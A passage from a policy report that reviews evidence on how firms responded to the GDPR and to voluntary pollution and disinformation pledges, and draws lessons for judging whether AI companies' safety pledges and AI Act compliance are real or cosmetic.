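Most companies seem to have started preparing early enough. The *GDPR Readiness Survey Report*, an early survey by the privacy think tank CIPL and the software company AvePoint, found that most of the companies surveyed had begun assessing the law's impact and planning a company-wide response.

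Many firms doubted they would comply with the GDPR on time. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 Ponemon Institute survey in which only 10 percent of firms expected to comply before May 2018. When ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage computer systems, asked a similar question, 33 percent of its European respondents said full compliance might have to wait until late 2018, and 17 percent said 2019 or later.

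The most detailed survey, IAPP-EY (2018), came out after the deadline. It is by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy workers, and its sponsor EY, an accounting and consulting firm. The IAPP invited subscribers of its daily newsletter to take part, and 550 people with in-house privacy jobs completed the survey. Companies that employ such people had probably prepared more than most. But privacy staff have a reason to stress how much work is left, and 65 percent of respondents said their budget was too small.

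Respondents whose firms had to comply answered the question "All things considered, how would you rate your current level of GDPR compliance?" on a scale from 0 to 10. Forty-four percent chose 8 or higher, 49 percent chose 3 to 7, and 7 percent chose 2 or lower. Nearly one in five thought their firm would never fully comply. *GDPR*, a news item from the law firm Pinsent Masons, described the 44 percent as businesses that believed they were "entirely compliant", but a respondent could choose 8 while knowing of several gaps.

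More than a year after the deadline, only 9 percent of 370 privacy professionals called their firms fully compliant, according to the IAPP's *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* (2019). The earlier figure of 44 percent also included firms that thought they were most of the way there, so the difference is very unlikely to mean that compliance fell that far in a year. Claimed readiness probably did rise around May 2018, but the survey questions differed too much to show by how much.

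The 2018 survey also gives a reason to distrust self-ratings in general. Among US firms, 53 percent rated themselves 8 or higher, compared with 38 percent of EU firms, but in nearly every category more EU respondents reported taking steps to comply. Firms that had done more work may have known more about what they still had to do.

Spending is harder to misjudge than a score out of ten, and it suggests that large companies prepared in advance. The average privacy budget at companies with at least 75,000 employees fell from $7.2 million in 2017 to $2.2 million in 2018. IAPP-EY interpret the fall as the end of a massive preparation effort, though few companies of that size answered. Many firms still had a lot to do. On average, they had spent $1.3 million on compliance in the previous year and expected to spend another $1.8 million.

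### Privacy policies and cookie notices

Firms mostly changed their privacy policies just before the GDPR applied. In *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies*, Degeling, Utz and colleagues (2018) studied the 500 most popular websites in each of the EU's 28 member states, a total of 6,759 sites after removing duplicates. They scanned the sites twelve times between January and October 2018. They also retrieved privacy policies dating back to March 2016 from the Internet Archive, so they could detect firms that changed their policies early.

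Half of the sites updated their policies in the month before 25 May 2018, the last 4 percent or so of the transition period. More than 60 percent had made no change in 2016 or 2017, although this comparison covers only about 800 policies in each of those years. Another 118 sites that had not changed their policies since early 2016 updated them in the month after the deadline.

Policy length suggests a slower build-up. The average policy grew from 2,145 words in March 2016 to 3,044 in March 2018 and 3,603 by late May, so about 60 percent of the growth came before the final two months. But the older versions came from the Internet Archive, which covered fewer of the sites, so part of this growth could be due to a change in the sample.

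Publishing a privacy policy late doesn't prove that a firm prepared late. Companies have little reason to tell users about new rights months before users have them, so some firms may have had the text ready in 2017 and waited until the GDPR applied to publish it. This doesn't explain why 1,281 sites had no privacy policy at all in January 2018. Only 350 of them had added one by the end of May.

Cookie notices, the banners that tell visitors how a site tracks them, spread in the same few months. The share of sites with a notice rose from 46.1 percent in January to 62.1 percent at the end of May, then rose by only 1.1 percentage points between June and November.

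Cookie notices predated the GDPR. Since 2009, an EU directive had required sites to obtain consent for cookies they didn't strictly need. Some sites without a notice may have used only necessary cookies, but many others had probably ignored the duty for years and responded only when the GDPR brought larger fines. Fourteen sites made a cosmetic change in 2018, adding a cookie notice but no privacy policy, although the GDPR's transparency rules in effect require every site to have one.

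Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2018), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, compared the contents of 6,278 English-language privacy policies before and after the GDPR applied. Some policies came from sites popular in the EU and others from sites around the world. More than 45 percent of the policies changed between March and July 2018.

The researchers had monthly copies of the policies from January 2016 onwards, so their data could show early changes. Their summary of the timing can't, because it includes only the major change closest to the deadline for each policy. A company that rewrote its policy in early 2017 and revised it again in June 2018 would appear only under June 2018.

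Their results on content are more useful. Policies from the EU group became 35 percent longer, and many more of them explained how long the company kept data. To measure compliance, the researchers used software to check each policy against seven requirements from the British regulator's guidance. On average, 15.1 percent of EU policies improved on a given requirement and 10.3 percent got worse. The software disagreed with human experts on about a fifth of these checks, roughly as often as the experts disagreed with one another, so some of the apparent improvements and declines are probably errors. The net gain of about five percentage points is more believable than either figure.

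Longer policies also weren't reliably more informative. About 25 percent of EU policies became more specific about what the company did with data, and 23 percent became less so. Linden and colleagues suggest that some companies covered more practices by describing each one more vaguely. AI developers' training-data summaries had a similar weakness.

### Tracking and outside vendors

The new notices mostly described tracking that went on as before. In January 2018, the sites that Degeling and colleagues scanned used an average of 3.5 outside tracking services, and that average had not changed significantly by June. The number of outside companies' cookies that sites set by default also stayed at about 5.4 per site. Very few of the sites changed their practices. Of those scanned, 146 had stopped using trackers or advertising services, and 37 now waited for the visitor's consent.

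Encryption improved much more. The share of sites that automatically sent visitors to an encrypted connection rose from 59.9 percent in December 2017 to 80.2 percent in November 2018. The GDPR requires firms to protect data, but crediting it with the whole 20-point gain would overstate its effect, because encryption was already spreading across the web, by an average of 1.9 points a month in this sample. The gain around the deadline was 3.9 points, so the law may have added about two points or brought some upgrades forward.

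In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg did find a drop in websites' use of outside technology vendors, which supply services such as advertising and visitor statistics. They followed more than 27,000 leading websites in many countries. In the week after the deadline, the number of vendors that sites used for EU residents fell by 15 percent. Sites tended to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. The 15 percent drop is the change around the deadline, so it wouldn't include vendors that sites had dropped months earlier.

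Fear of fines seems to have played a part. In a 2020 version of the paper, Johnson and colleagues reported that sites facing larger potential penalties removed more vendors. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) describes the drop in vendors as temporary in its review of earlier research. Websites may have removed vendors as a precaution and brought them back once they had consent tools, or once they saw that regulators weren't punishing sites like theirs, and the timing fits either explanation.

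It's unclear why one team found a drop in vendors and the other found no change in trackers. They studied different websites and counted different services. Degeling and colleagues also compared January with June, so they could have missed a rise in the spring followed by a fall in May.

The law itself also makes tracking difficult to measure. Researchers usually visit sites with an automated browser, which never clicks "accept". If a site waits for consent before it loads trackers, the browser finds none, even if nearly every human visitor accepts and gets tracked as before. According to *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021), this explains why a large public dataset appears to show a sharp and lasting fall in the number of sites with trackers after May 2018. Waiting for consent is a substantive change, since visitors can now refuse, but a study that measures only the trackers loaded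 before consent will overstate how much tracking disappeared.

### Stored data

Cloud computing records give more direct evidence of what firms did with data internally. Demirer and colleagues used seven years of records from one of the largest cloud providers, which show how much data each customer stored each month. They compared about 16,300 firms that used data centres only in Europe with about 16,400 that used them only in the United States, matching firms by industry and amount of cloud use. The US firms suggest what might have happened without the GDPR, and are a better control than most GDPR research has.

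This design could easily have detected early preparation, because it covers each quarter of the two years before the deadline, but it showed little sign of any. Storage by European and American firms followed nearly the same path until May 2018. European firms stored 12.9 percent less than comparable US firms in the first year after the deadline and 25.7 percent less in the second. The gap had reached about 35 percent by the seventh quarter, according to NBER's *Firm Responses to the EU's Data Privacy Requirements*. European firms' storage may only have grown more slowly, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that they deleted data.

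Because storage declined gradually, it looks as if many firms began the slow part of the work around the deadline, or found out only then how much the rules would cost them. If they had redesigned how they handled data during the transition and waited until the deadline to apply the changes, storage should have dropped abruptly in May 2018. In the IAPP's 2018 survey, 76 percent of firms said that the GDPR had led them to delete data and another 21 percent intended to do so soon, which suggests that the decline was at least partly deliberate.

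Two of the study's limitations matter for AI. It leaves out multinational firms, which are most like Google or Microsoft and probably had the largest preparation budgets. It also lacks information on which data a firm stored, so a firm that protected personal data much better without storing less of it would appear unchanged.

### Apps that disappeared and apps that never launched

App removals are the strongest hint that some firms acted before the deadline, though the evidence is disputed. Janßen and colleagues tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store each quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared per quarter until late 2017, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018.

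The researchers expected the GDPR to affect existing and new apps at different times. An existing app keeps earning money until its developer has to pay for compliance, so the developer has no reason to withdraw it early. A new app will earn most of its money after the deadline, so the law can start to discourage launches well before it applies. The number of new apps fell in both Google's and Apple's stores as the GDPR approached, and by late 2018 it had halved. But when the researchers corrected for the time it took them to discover each new app in Google's store, they found almost no decline before the law applied.

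In a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), Kollnig and Binns argue that Google itself removed many of the apps in the surge of disappearances. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was also removing apps without proper privacy policies. Nearly 117,000 apps disappeared on one day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR applied. By contrast, the number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed between the first and second quarters of 2018.

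Janßen and colleagues concluded that Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the surge. They also found that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to disappear in the quarter after the deadline as apps that asked for none. Either the GDPR or a clean-up by Google that targeted privacy violations could explain that difference, and without a comparison group, the researchers can't separate the two.

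In a survey of 650 German app developers in October 2019, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the GDPR's requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law probably removed some apps, but the true number could be far below the million or so that the raw figures imply.

### Which changes came first

| Type of change | Before May 2018 | Around the deadline | Afterwards |
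|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy policies | Over 60% of sites made no change in 2016 or 2017 | Half of sites updated theirs in the final month | Few sites added one |
| Cookie notices | On 46% of sites in January 2018 | On 62% by the end of May | Up about 1 point by November |
| Trackers on websites | 3.5 per site in January 2018 | No significant change | No later count |
| Outside technology vendors | No early fall reported | Down 15% in the following week | The fall was temporary |
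| Data stored by EU firms | Same trend as US firms | Start of a gradual decline | 13% below US firms in the first year, 26% in the second |
| New apps | Raw counts falling, corrected figures nearly flat | Decline | About half the earlier rate by late 2018 |

Firms changed their documents and notices within a few weeks of the deadline and then stopped. Their handling of data changed later, more slowly and not everywhere. This resembles the decoupling theory's prediction that policies change first and practice follows, except that firms didn't produce the policies early either. The theory also predicts that practice will follow once outsiders can check it, but storage fell considerably even though few outsiders can see how much data a firm keeps. Trackers hardly changed, although anyone can detect them with a browser extension.

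Money may explain this better than visibility does. Firms lose advertising revenue when they remove trackers. Storing rarely used data brings in little, and after May 2018 it also carried a legal risk. European firms' computing fell too, by 15 percent in the second year, so they weren't only deleting unused files, but firms generally give up their least valuable data first.

The preparation theory fits the evidence worst. It predicts that firms would change steadily before the GDPR applied, but there is little sign of this except in the budgets of very large companies.

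### The regulators' first year

Regulators started slowly. *Analyzing GDPR Compliance Through the Lens of Privacy Policy* (2019) counts 91 reported fines by January 2019, eight months after the deadline. The law affects more than 20 million firms, so fewer than one in 200,000 had received a reported fine. Investigations take time, and regulators don't publish every fine, but an ordinary firm could reasonably conclude that it was unlikely to be among the first fined.

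Claiming to comply was also easy. The same paper examined the privacy policies of ten large cloud services that described themselves as GDPR-compliant and found possible violations in them.

Enforcement grew later. By April 2022, regulators had imposed 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion, according to the tracker Janßen and colleagues cite. Meta received the largest fine in the data Demirer and colleagues collected, €1.2 billion in May 2023, five years after the deadline. A quarter of the 1,730 fines in those data were below €2,000, so small businesses weren't exempt.

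The evidence is mixed on whether firms relaxed after the quiet first year. Websites brought back outside vendors, and hardly any of the sites that still had no privacy policy in May had added one by the autumn. But European firms' data storage fell further in the second year than in the first, which is hard to explain if firms had decided that the law didn't matter. Demirer and colleagues also found that storage fell about six percentage points more in countries where firms considered the regulator stricter, but the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance.

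Some of the pressure to comply may have come from customers rather than regulators. The GDPR requires a company to check that any firm processing data on its behalf also complies, and a quarter of respondents to the IAPP-EY survey said they had changed such suppliers because of the law. Losing a contract hurts an unprepared supplier immediately, whereas a fine may take years. Businesses that buy AI models could put similar pressure on developers, particularly if the buyers also have duties under the AI Act.

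### What carries over to the AI Act

AI developers will probably rush to comply at the deadline, as firms did with the GDPR, because they have already done so with their training-data summaries. Under the GDPR, the duties and the fines started on the same day, so nobody can tell which of them firms were responding to. The AI Act helps to interpret that rush because it set the start of fines a year after the start of the duties, and the large developers mostly waited until fines were due to start.

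If firms prepare for the high-risk rules as they did for the GDPR, delaying those rules will have postponed most of the visible work. When the Commission proposed the delay, the original date was about nine months away. At the same point before the GDPR, in August 2017, most websites hadn't changed their policies. Few companies would therefore have had much finished work to abandon, and most of the new documents should now appear in the autumn of 2027. Firms had no hope of a delay before the GDPR, but the high-risk date has already moved once, so they may wait longer this time in case it moves again.

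When the GDPR applied, EU countries had had data protection rules since the 1990s, and almost 80 percent of the websites in Degeling and colleagues' sample already had a privacy policy in January 2018. Most of these websites had to revise an existing document, which a lawyer can do in a month. A company that makes hiring software and has never tested it for bias or kept the required records can't finish on time if it starts in the last month. AI companies therefore have more reason to begin early than websites did, but also more reason to ask for another delay.

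Late standards only partly excuse companies that wait to comply with the AI Act. The GDPR was also vague. It required firms to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", taking into account the state of the art and the cost, but left the details to them. The EU kept to the date anyway, and firms complied imperfectly. Still, waiting makes more sense under the AI Act than it did in 2017, at least for the parts of the Act that the standards cover, because firms facing the GDPR had no detailed official standards to wait for.

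The GDPR applied to old and new apps alike, so developers gained nothing by launching just before the deadline. The AI Act, however, exempts high-risk systems put on the market before December 2027, which gives companies a reason to hurry their releases. The number of new products would then rise before the deadline, but the rise would not show that companies were ready to comply.

The biggest difference between the GDPR and AI cases is the firms involved. Most GDPR research covers thousands of websites, apps and medium-sized companies, too many for regulators to check one by one. The AI Office has far fewer providers of general-purpose models to supervise, so OpenAI or Google can't expect to escape notice as a small website could. These developers also resemble the very large companies whose privacy budgets peaked before the GDPR applied. They may well prepare earlier than the average firm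 in the GDPR research did, with or without a pledge, while the hundreds of smaller companies in the AI Pact are more likely to behave like the websites.

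## Earlier voluntary programmes studied with comparison groups

Researchers have rarely compared AI companies that signed a pledge with similar companies that didn't. They have made such comparisons for several American pollution programmes of the 1990s, in which hundreds of companies promised improvements that no law required. The government required factories to report their toxic emissions whether or not their companies had joined, so outsiders could track both groups. Most of these programmes only loosely resembled early compliance pledges, because they had no set date for legal requirements to take effect and some companies joined hoping that no law would follow.

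### How researchers deal with selection

The simplest method is matching, in which researchers pair each member of a programme with a non-member of similar size, industry and past emissions, and compare the two. Matching controls only for characteristics that the researchers can observe. A new chief executive who cares about pollution may both join the programme and clean up the factories, but databases don't record how much executives care about pollution.

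A second method compares how much members and non-members changed over the same period. Suppose members cut their emissions from 100 tonnes to 70, a fall of 30 percent, while non-members went from 80 to 60, a fall of 25 percent. The programme's estimated effect is then five percentage points, not 30. Members can start with higher emissions, but the two groups must have been following the same trend before the programme started.

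The third method needs an instrument, something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other connection with its emissions. A lottery for invitations would be ideal. If invited firms polluted 2 percent less than the rest, and 20 percent of them joined only because they were invited, then joining cut emissions by about 10 percent among the firms that joined for that reason. Programmes rarely hold lotteries, so researchers look for a close substitute.

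### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body for chemical companies, launched Responsible Care in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets, so a company could arguably meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less office paper.

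Members assessed their own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by their chief executive. No outsider had to check the report. The association could expel members but hadn't expelled any for falling short, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical companies and their 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions data from the government's Toxics Release Inventory, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same sector.

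Larger and better-known companies were more likely to be members, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. King and Lenox suggest that dirty companies had the most to learn from the programme and most needed protection from critics and regulators. Voluntary programmes can therefore attract worse performers, the opposite of what seems likely for AI pledges.

After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2. Comparing individual facilities instead of whole companies narrows the gap, but non-members still sped up more. The evidence that members did worse is fairly weak, because one part of the difference is no longer statistically significant when the researchers compare each company only with itself over time. That test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members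 did not improve faster in any of the tests.

The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Without a comparison to non-members, that drop would have looked like a success for Responsible Care.

King and Lenox raise the possibility that Responsible Care worked mainly on non-members, by drawing critics' attention to them. Defenders of the White House commitments make a similar argument about practices that spread beyond the signatories. The chemical data can't rule out such an effect, though Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). By then the industry was defending Responsible Care by pointing to changes in it, including a new mandatory security programme with outside verification.

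### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 priority chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. The EPA reported that the country had reached the 50 percent target in 1994. But the EPA measured from 1988, so it counted cuts that companies had made before the programme began. It also counted cuts by companies that never joined.

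The incentives were weak. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, describe a programme in which companies did not have to set numerical targets and faced no penalty for dropping out. Participants got favourable publicity, some technical information and a certificate. Innes and Sam quote the EPA's assurance that joining was "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would not be inspected less for joining or more for refusing.

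Researchers disagree about the results. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies, corrected for selection, and found that participants reduced their toxic releases more than non-participants did. Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at manufacturers in 19 industry groups and concluded that the fall between 1991 and 1995 came from an independent trend. (The two Khannas are different people.)

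The disagreement is largely about what companies would have done without the programme. If a company had been cutting its releases by 10 percent a year before 1991 and continued at that rate, a comparison with companies making slower cuts would wrongly credit the programme with the difference.

In their 2011 study, Vidovic and Khanna tried to get around this by comparing factories that had made their own commitment to the EPA with factories that had not, all owned by participating companies. Across 2,034 factories belonging to 197 companies, the ones that had committed did not cut their releases of the 17 chemicals more than the others did. This comparison is clever because the parent company got the good publicity, so a factory gained little by signing for show. However, if head offices kept their promises by ordering cuts at every factory, the study would find no difference even though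 the pledge had worked.

*Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012) found that participants reduced releases significantly faster than non-participants, though the effect looked weaker when measured with company-level participation. Researchers still hadn't settled whether the programme worked 21 years after it began, even though they had mandatory emissions data, a clear baseline and over a thousand participants to study.

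The 33/50 programme also offers a rough test of whether firms sign up to prepare for a law, because upcoming federal standards for hazardous air pollutants covered some of the same emissions. If firms were preparing for the standards, factories that released more of those pollutants should have been more likely to join. Vidovic and Khanna review three factory-level studies on this point, and only one found that they were. Two found that factories with more inspections or penalties under the Clean Air Act were more likely to join, which suggests that existing enforcement mattered more than the upcoming rules.

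### Early and late joiners in Climate Challenge

Climate Challenge was openly an attempt to pre-empt regulation. The Clinton administration was considering limiting greenhouse gases through tradable permits, and American electricity companies wanted to show that they could cut emissions without such limits. The Department of Energy, which ran the programme with the industry's trade bodies, wrote that an effective voluntary effort "may negate the need for legislation or regulation". Each company chose its own commitment for the year 2000 and could leave without penalty.

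Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, studied 132 large utilities. Sixty-two joined a voluntary programme in March 1995, 21 joined later, and 49 stayed out. The early joiners emitted significantly less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity than the utilities that stayed out, but the late joiners did not, and neither did participants as a whole.

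The two groups joined under different circumstances. Early joiners were more prominent, spent more on dealing with regulators, and operated in states whose members of Congress voted for more environmental laws. They had also invested more in pollution controls before joining. Late joiners had invested less than even the companies that stayed out. By the time they joined, the programme was known as a success and staying out had become embarrassing. One campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the nation's worst polluters partly because it hadn't joined.

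The early joiners' reported advantage is hard to believe. Delmas and Montes-Sancho report a relative decrease of 14.1 percent for early joiners and 1.6 percent for all participants. In their worked example, an average utility that joined early would go from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, a fall of 70 percent, or 14.1 percent per year over five years. Very few utilities could have replaced so much of their coal and gas in that time.

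Their correction for selection is also open to question. They predicted each utility's chance of joining from factors such as its trade association membership and its state's voting record in Congress, then tested whether those predicted chances explained its emissions. These factors serve as instruments, so they should affect emissions only through the decision to join. But a utility in a state with green politicians has reason to pollute less whether or not it joins. The analysis also omits each utility's emissions from before the programme, so the early joiners may have been cleaner from the start.

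Early signatories of the White House commitments also scored higher than later ones, but in both cases the early group was more prominent and probably already closer to meeting the commitments. The warning about late joiners seems more useful. A company's signature is weaker evidence that it will change anything if it signs once the scheme is well known and not signing looks bad.

### When companies follow through

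Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when promises to self-regulate lead to better compliance, using data on American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions.

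Inspecting a company is different from threatening it, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Short and Toffel's explanation is that some organisations want to comply, and that enforcement can strengthen or weaken that motive depending on the tools regulators use. A company that commits while under threat may only want to end the threat. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises, so self-regulation was least effective for the companies that most needed to improve.

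For AI, this suggests that signing matters less than what regulators do afterwards. A Code of Practice signatory is somewhat like a closely watched factory if it expects the AI Office to request documents and test models from both it and its rivals. The comparison does not fit an AI Pact signatory that owes one report after twelve months.

Reviews of the wider research are mostly discouraging. Darnall and Sides combined nine studies published between 1999 and 2007 and found disappointing results, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). Some participants took the credit without pursuing the goals, and others met goals that were weaker than those non-participants had set themselves. The magazine Resources (2007) summarised a set of case studies, including one of the 33/50 programme, and found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic improvements. It concluded that voluntary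 efforts still have an important role, but not where governments want major changes in behaviour.

### The EU disinformation code

The closest case in technology is the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, under which online platforms promised to support fact-checkers, make political advertising more transparent and stop those who spread disinformation from earning money from advertising. It contains 43 commitments and 128 measures, according to its official website, the Transparency Centre. Platforms choose which of them to sign up to.

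The code gained legal weight through the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In January 2025 the signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok, asked for it to become an official code of conduct under the DSA, which it did on 1 July 2025. EUbusiness reports that full adherence can now count as an appropriate way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks they must address under the DSA, and that their annual independent audits cover the code's commitments.

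As this change approached in early 2025, the platforms reduced their commitments by 31 percent, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The organisation found most of their reasons vague or insufficient. Microsoft made the largest cuts. According to Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation*, Microsoft and Google withdrew from every fact-checking measure, and they and TikTok withdrew from every measure on political advertising. Meta kept its fact-checking commitments for the time being.

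Some of these cuts may have been reasonable. The three companies that dropped the advertising measures said they ban political advertising, so the measures no longer applied to them. However, Democracy Reporting International and others have documented users getting around the bans.

The timing suggests that platforms didn't want auditors to hold them to promises they had made when nobody could enforce them. Other explanations are possible, since fact-checking had become politically contentious and Meta was already planning to replace it with notes written by users, as X had done. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* points out that platforms had chosen to bring a separate code on online hate under the DSA. So legal weight alone didn't deter them, and it seems to have mattered most for promises they had come to regard as costly or unwelcome.

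X left the disinformation code in 2023. Thierry Breton, then the responsible commissioner, replied that the DSA would oblige it to fight disinformation anyway from 25 August that year, according to eucrim's *Signatories and Commission Assess Strengthened Code of Practice on Disinformation*. Meta was in much the same position when it refused to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, because the law would apply to it whether or not it signed.

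Independent researchers have also checked compliance with the disinformation code. *But did they really?* describes what its authors believe was the first comprehensive monitoring of the platforms that signed the code. They built a framework for judging compliance and applied it to the platforms' reports from early 2023. This approach can measure whether platforms kept their commitments, but it can't isolate the effect of pledging because it includes no platforms outside the code.

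It could become the first half of a before-and-after comparison, though. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation signatories publish their latest reports* announced the first reports since the code gained legal weight, which cover July to December 2025. Applying the same framework to these reports would show whether platforms keep their remaining promises better now that auditors check them. Researchers would also have to count the abandoned promises, because a platform can raise its compliance rate by dropping promises it wasn't keeping.

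The code also still lacked a good measure of its effects when the Commission and the board of national regulators endorsed the change in February 2025. They asked signatories to implement "Structural Indicators" meant to help assess its impact, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### How the theories fare

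Under the pre-emption account, signatories should do more than other firms. In Climate Challenge, the clearest test, participants as a whole did not. The early joiners fit the account better. They faced the most political pressure, and Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest that these firms tolerated inactive members because open defections might have caused the agreement to collapse.

The signalling account predicts that a pledge that firms can make without giving anything up will attract careful and careless firms alike. In Responsible Care, dirtier companies were more likely to be members. Combined with Short and Toffel's finding about poor compliers, this raises the possibility that the companies with the most to gain from signing AI pledges are the least likely to follow through. Large AI developers with good safety records also signed the main schemes, so a signature isn't a bad sign in itself,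 but it is only weak evidence that a company will be careful.

Decoupling, in which companies keep formal commitments without following them in practice, describes Climate Challenge's late joiners fairly well and fits the finding that follow-through depends on surveillance. It fits the disinformation code less well, because the platforms withdrew some of their commitments before the audits began. A company can close the gap between promise and practice by doing more or by promising less, and promising less is usually easier. xAI and Google DeepMind may also have chosen to promise less when they loosened their safety frameworks shortly before California's law took effect.

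### What the successful programmes had

King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. King added that these programmes also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and have forums where members can revise the rules.

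The best example in this literature comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to raise safety standards. King and Lenox cite a detailed study by Joseph Rees, who judged the institute highly successful. Twice the institute passed its own assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which Rees called a "gorilla in the closet", and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

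| Programme | Who checked members | What could happen to a member that fell short | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | Members themselves | Expulsion, which the association never used | No faster improvement than non-members |
| 33/50 | Nobody checked pledges, but emissions reports were mandatory | Nothing | Studies disagree |
| Climate Challenge | Department of Energy, from members' own reports | Nothing | No overall difference; possibly lower emissions among early joiners |
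| Nuclear institute | The institute, with a regulator behind it | Referral to the regulator, even shutdown | Judged highly successful, but without a comparison group |

Among the AI schemes, only the Code of Practice for general-purpose models is backed by a comparable regulatory threat, because the AI Office can now enforce the underlying law. The White House and Seoul commitments had only the uncertain prospect of legislation behind them, and the AI Pact mainly anticipates high-risk rules that no authority can enforce yet.

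None of the four schemes requires independent audits of whether signatories keep their pledges, nor does any have a well-developed procedure for expelling those that don't. Eight small organisations disappeared from the list of Code signatories without explanation, so other companies could not tell whether the Commission had removed any of them for falling short.

AI developers can't easily copy the nuclear model by themselves. King and Lenox point out that antitrust rules often limit how far companies in an industry can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement, which could restrict a body such as the Frontier Model Forum. The leading AI developers are few, as nuclear operators were, but they compete fiercely, whereas regulation shielded nuclear operators from much competition.

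### Is pollution too different from AI?

American law required chemical plants to report their emissions in pounds every year. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how carefully AI developers test their models. King and Lenox admit that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. Pledges by AI developers may therefore have effects that researchers would miss, and the disappointing results for pollution programmes may be weak evidence about AI pledges.

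This objection is right about what researchers can detect, but it doesn't make AI pledges more likely to work. King and Lenox argue that membership can serve as a "smoke screen" only while outsiders find it hard to judge members' behaviour. Chemical companies had to publish comparable figures, yet members improved no faster than non-members. An AI company that promises better internal testing could much more easily do nothing without being noticed. Vidovic and Khanna used data from mandatory reporting because they cite evidence that companies' voluntary disclosures of greenhouse gas cuts gave a biased picture. Most of what is known about AI companies' internal practices comes from voluntary disclosure.

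Responsible Care's codes also covered emergency preparedness, but King and Lenox measured routine emissions because serious accidents were too rare to show whether members had become safer. Members might therefore have prevented a disaster without any effect on the results. This problem is worse for AI safety frameworks, whose main purpose is to prevent catastrophes that have never happened.

Some AI promises, however, are easy to check, such as publishing a safety framework or marking images. For these, the small number of companies is a bigger obstacle than measurement. King and Lenox had about 1,500 firms to compare, and the studies in the dispute over 33/50 used data on thousands of factories. Only around a dozen companies develop the most advanced AI models, and most of them have signed at least one pledge, which leaves a comparison group of two or three, too small for any statistical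 method to show much. The AI Pact is more promising because it has far more signatories and thousands of similar European companies never signed, but researchers would need to know what both groups were doing before September 2024.

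## How to tell real adoption from cosmetic adoption

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by early October 2026, AI companies were beginning to adopt another pledge, a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. To tell whether such a pledge changes anything, regulators, journalists and researchers need indicators, meaning practices they can observe, date and compare between companies.

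### Four tests for an indicator

A good indicator lets an outsider answer four questions:

1. Did the practice change after the company signed?
2. Did it change more at signatories than at similar companies that didn't sign?
3. Did the change cost the company something?
4. Can an outsider check it?

If a company changes more than other companies do after signing a pledge, that is evidence that the pledge had an effect. Adoption is more likely to be substantive if the change is costly and outsiders can check it. A company can easily meet one of these tests without the other. For example, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview at some cost to itself, but it had a policy of that kind before it signed the Seoul commitments.

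Announcing a policy takes much less money and effort than carrying it out, so what a company does to follow its policy is better evidence of real adoption than the announcement. In *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, Westphal and Zajac studied large US corporations that came under outside pressure in the late 1980s and early 1990s to adopt programmes to buy back their own shares. Some companies carried out their plans, while others left them largely symbolic. The number of shares bought would have shown this difference, which a count of plans would have missed. For AI developers, publishing a safety framework is like announcing a buyback plan, while postponing a release is closer to buying the shares.

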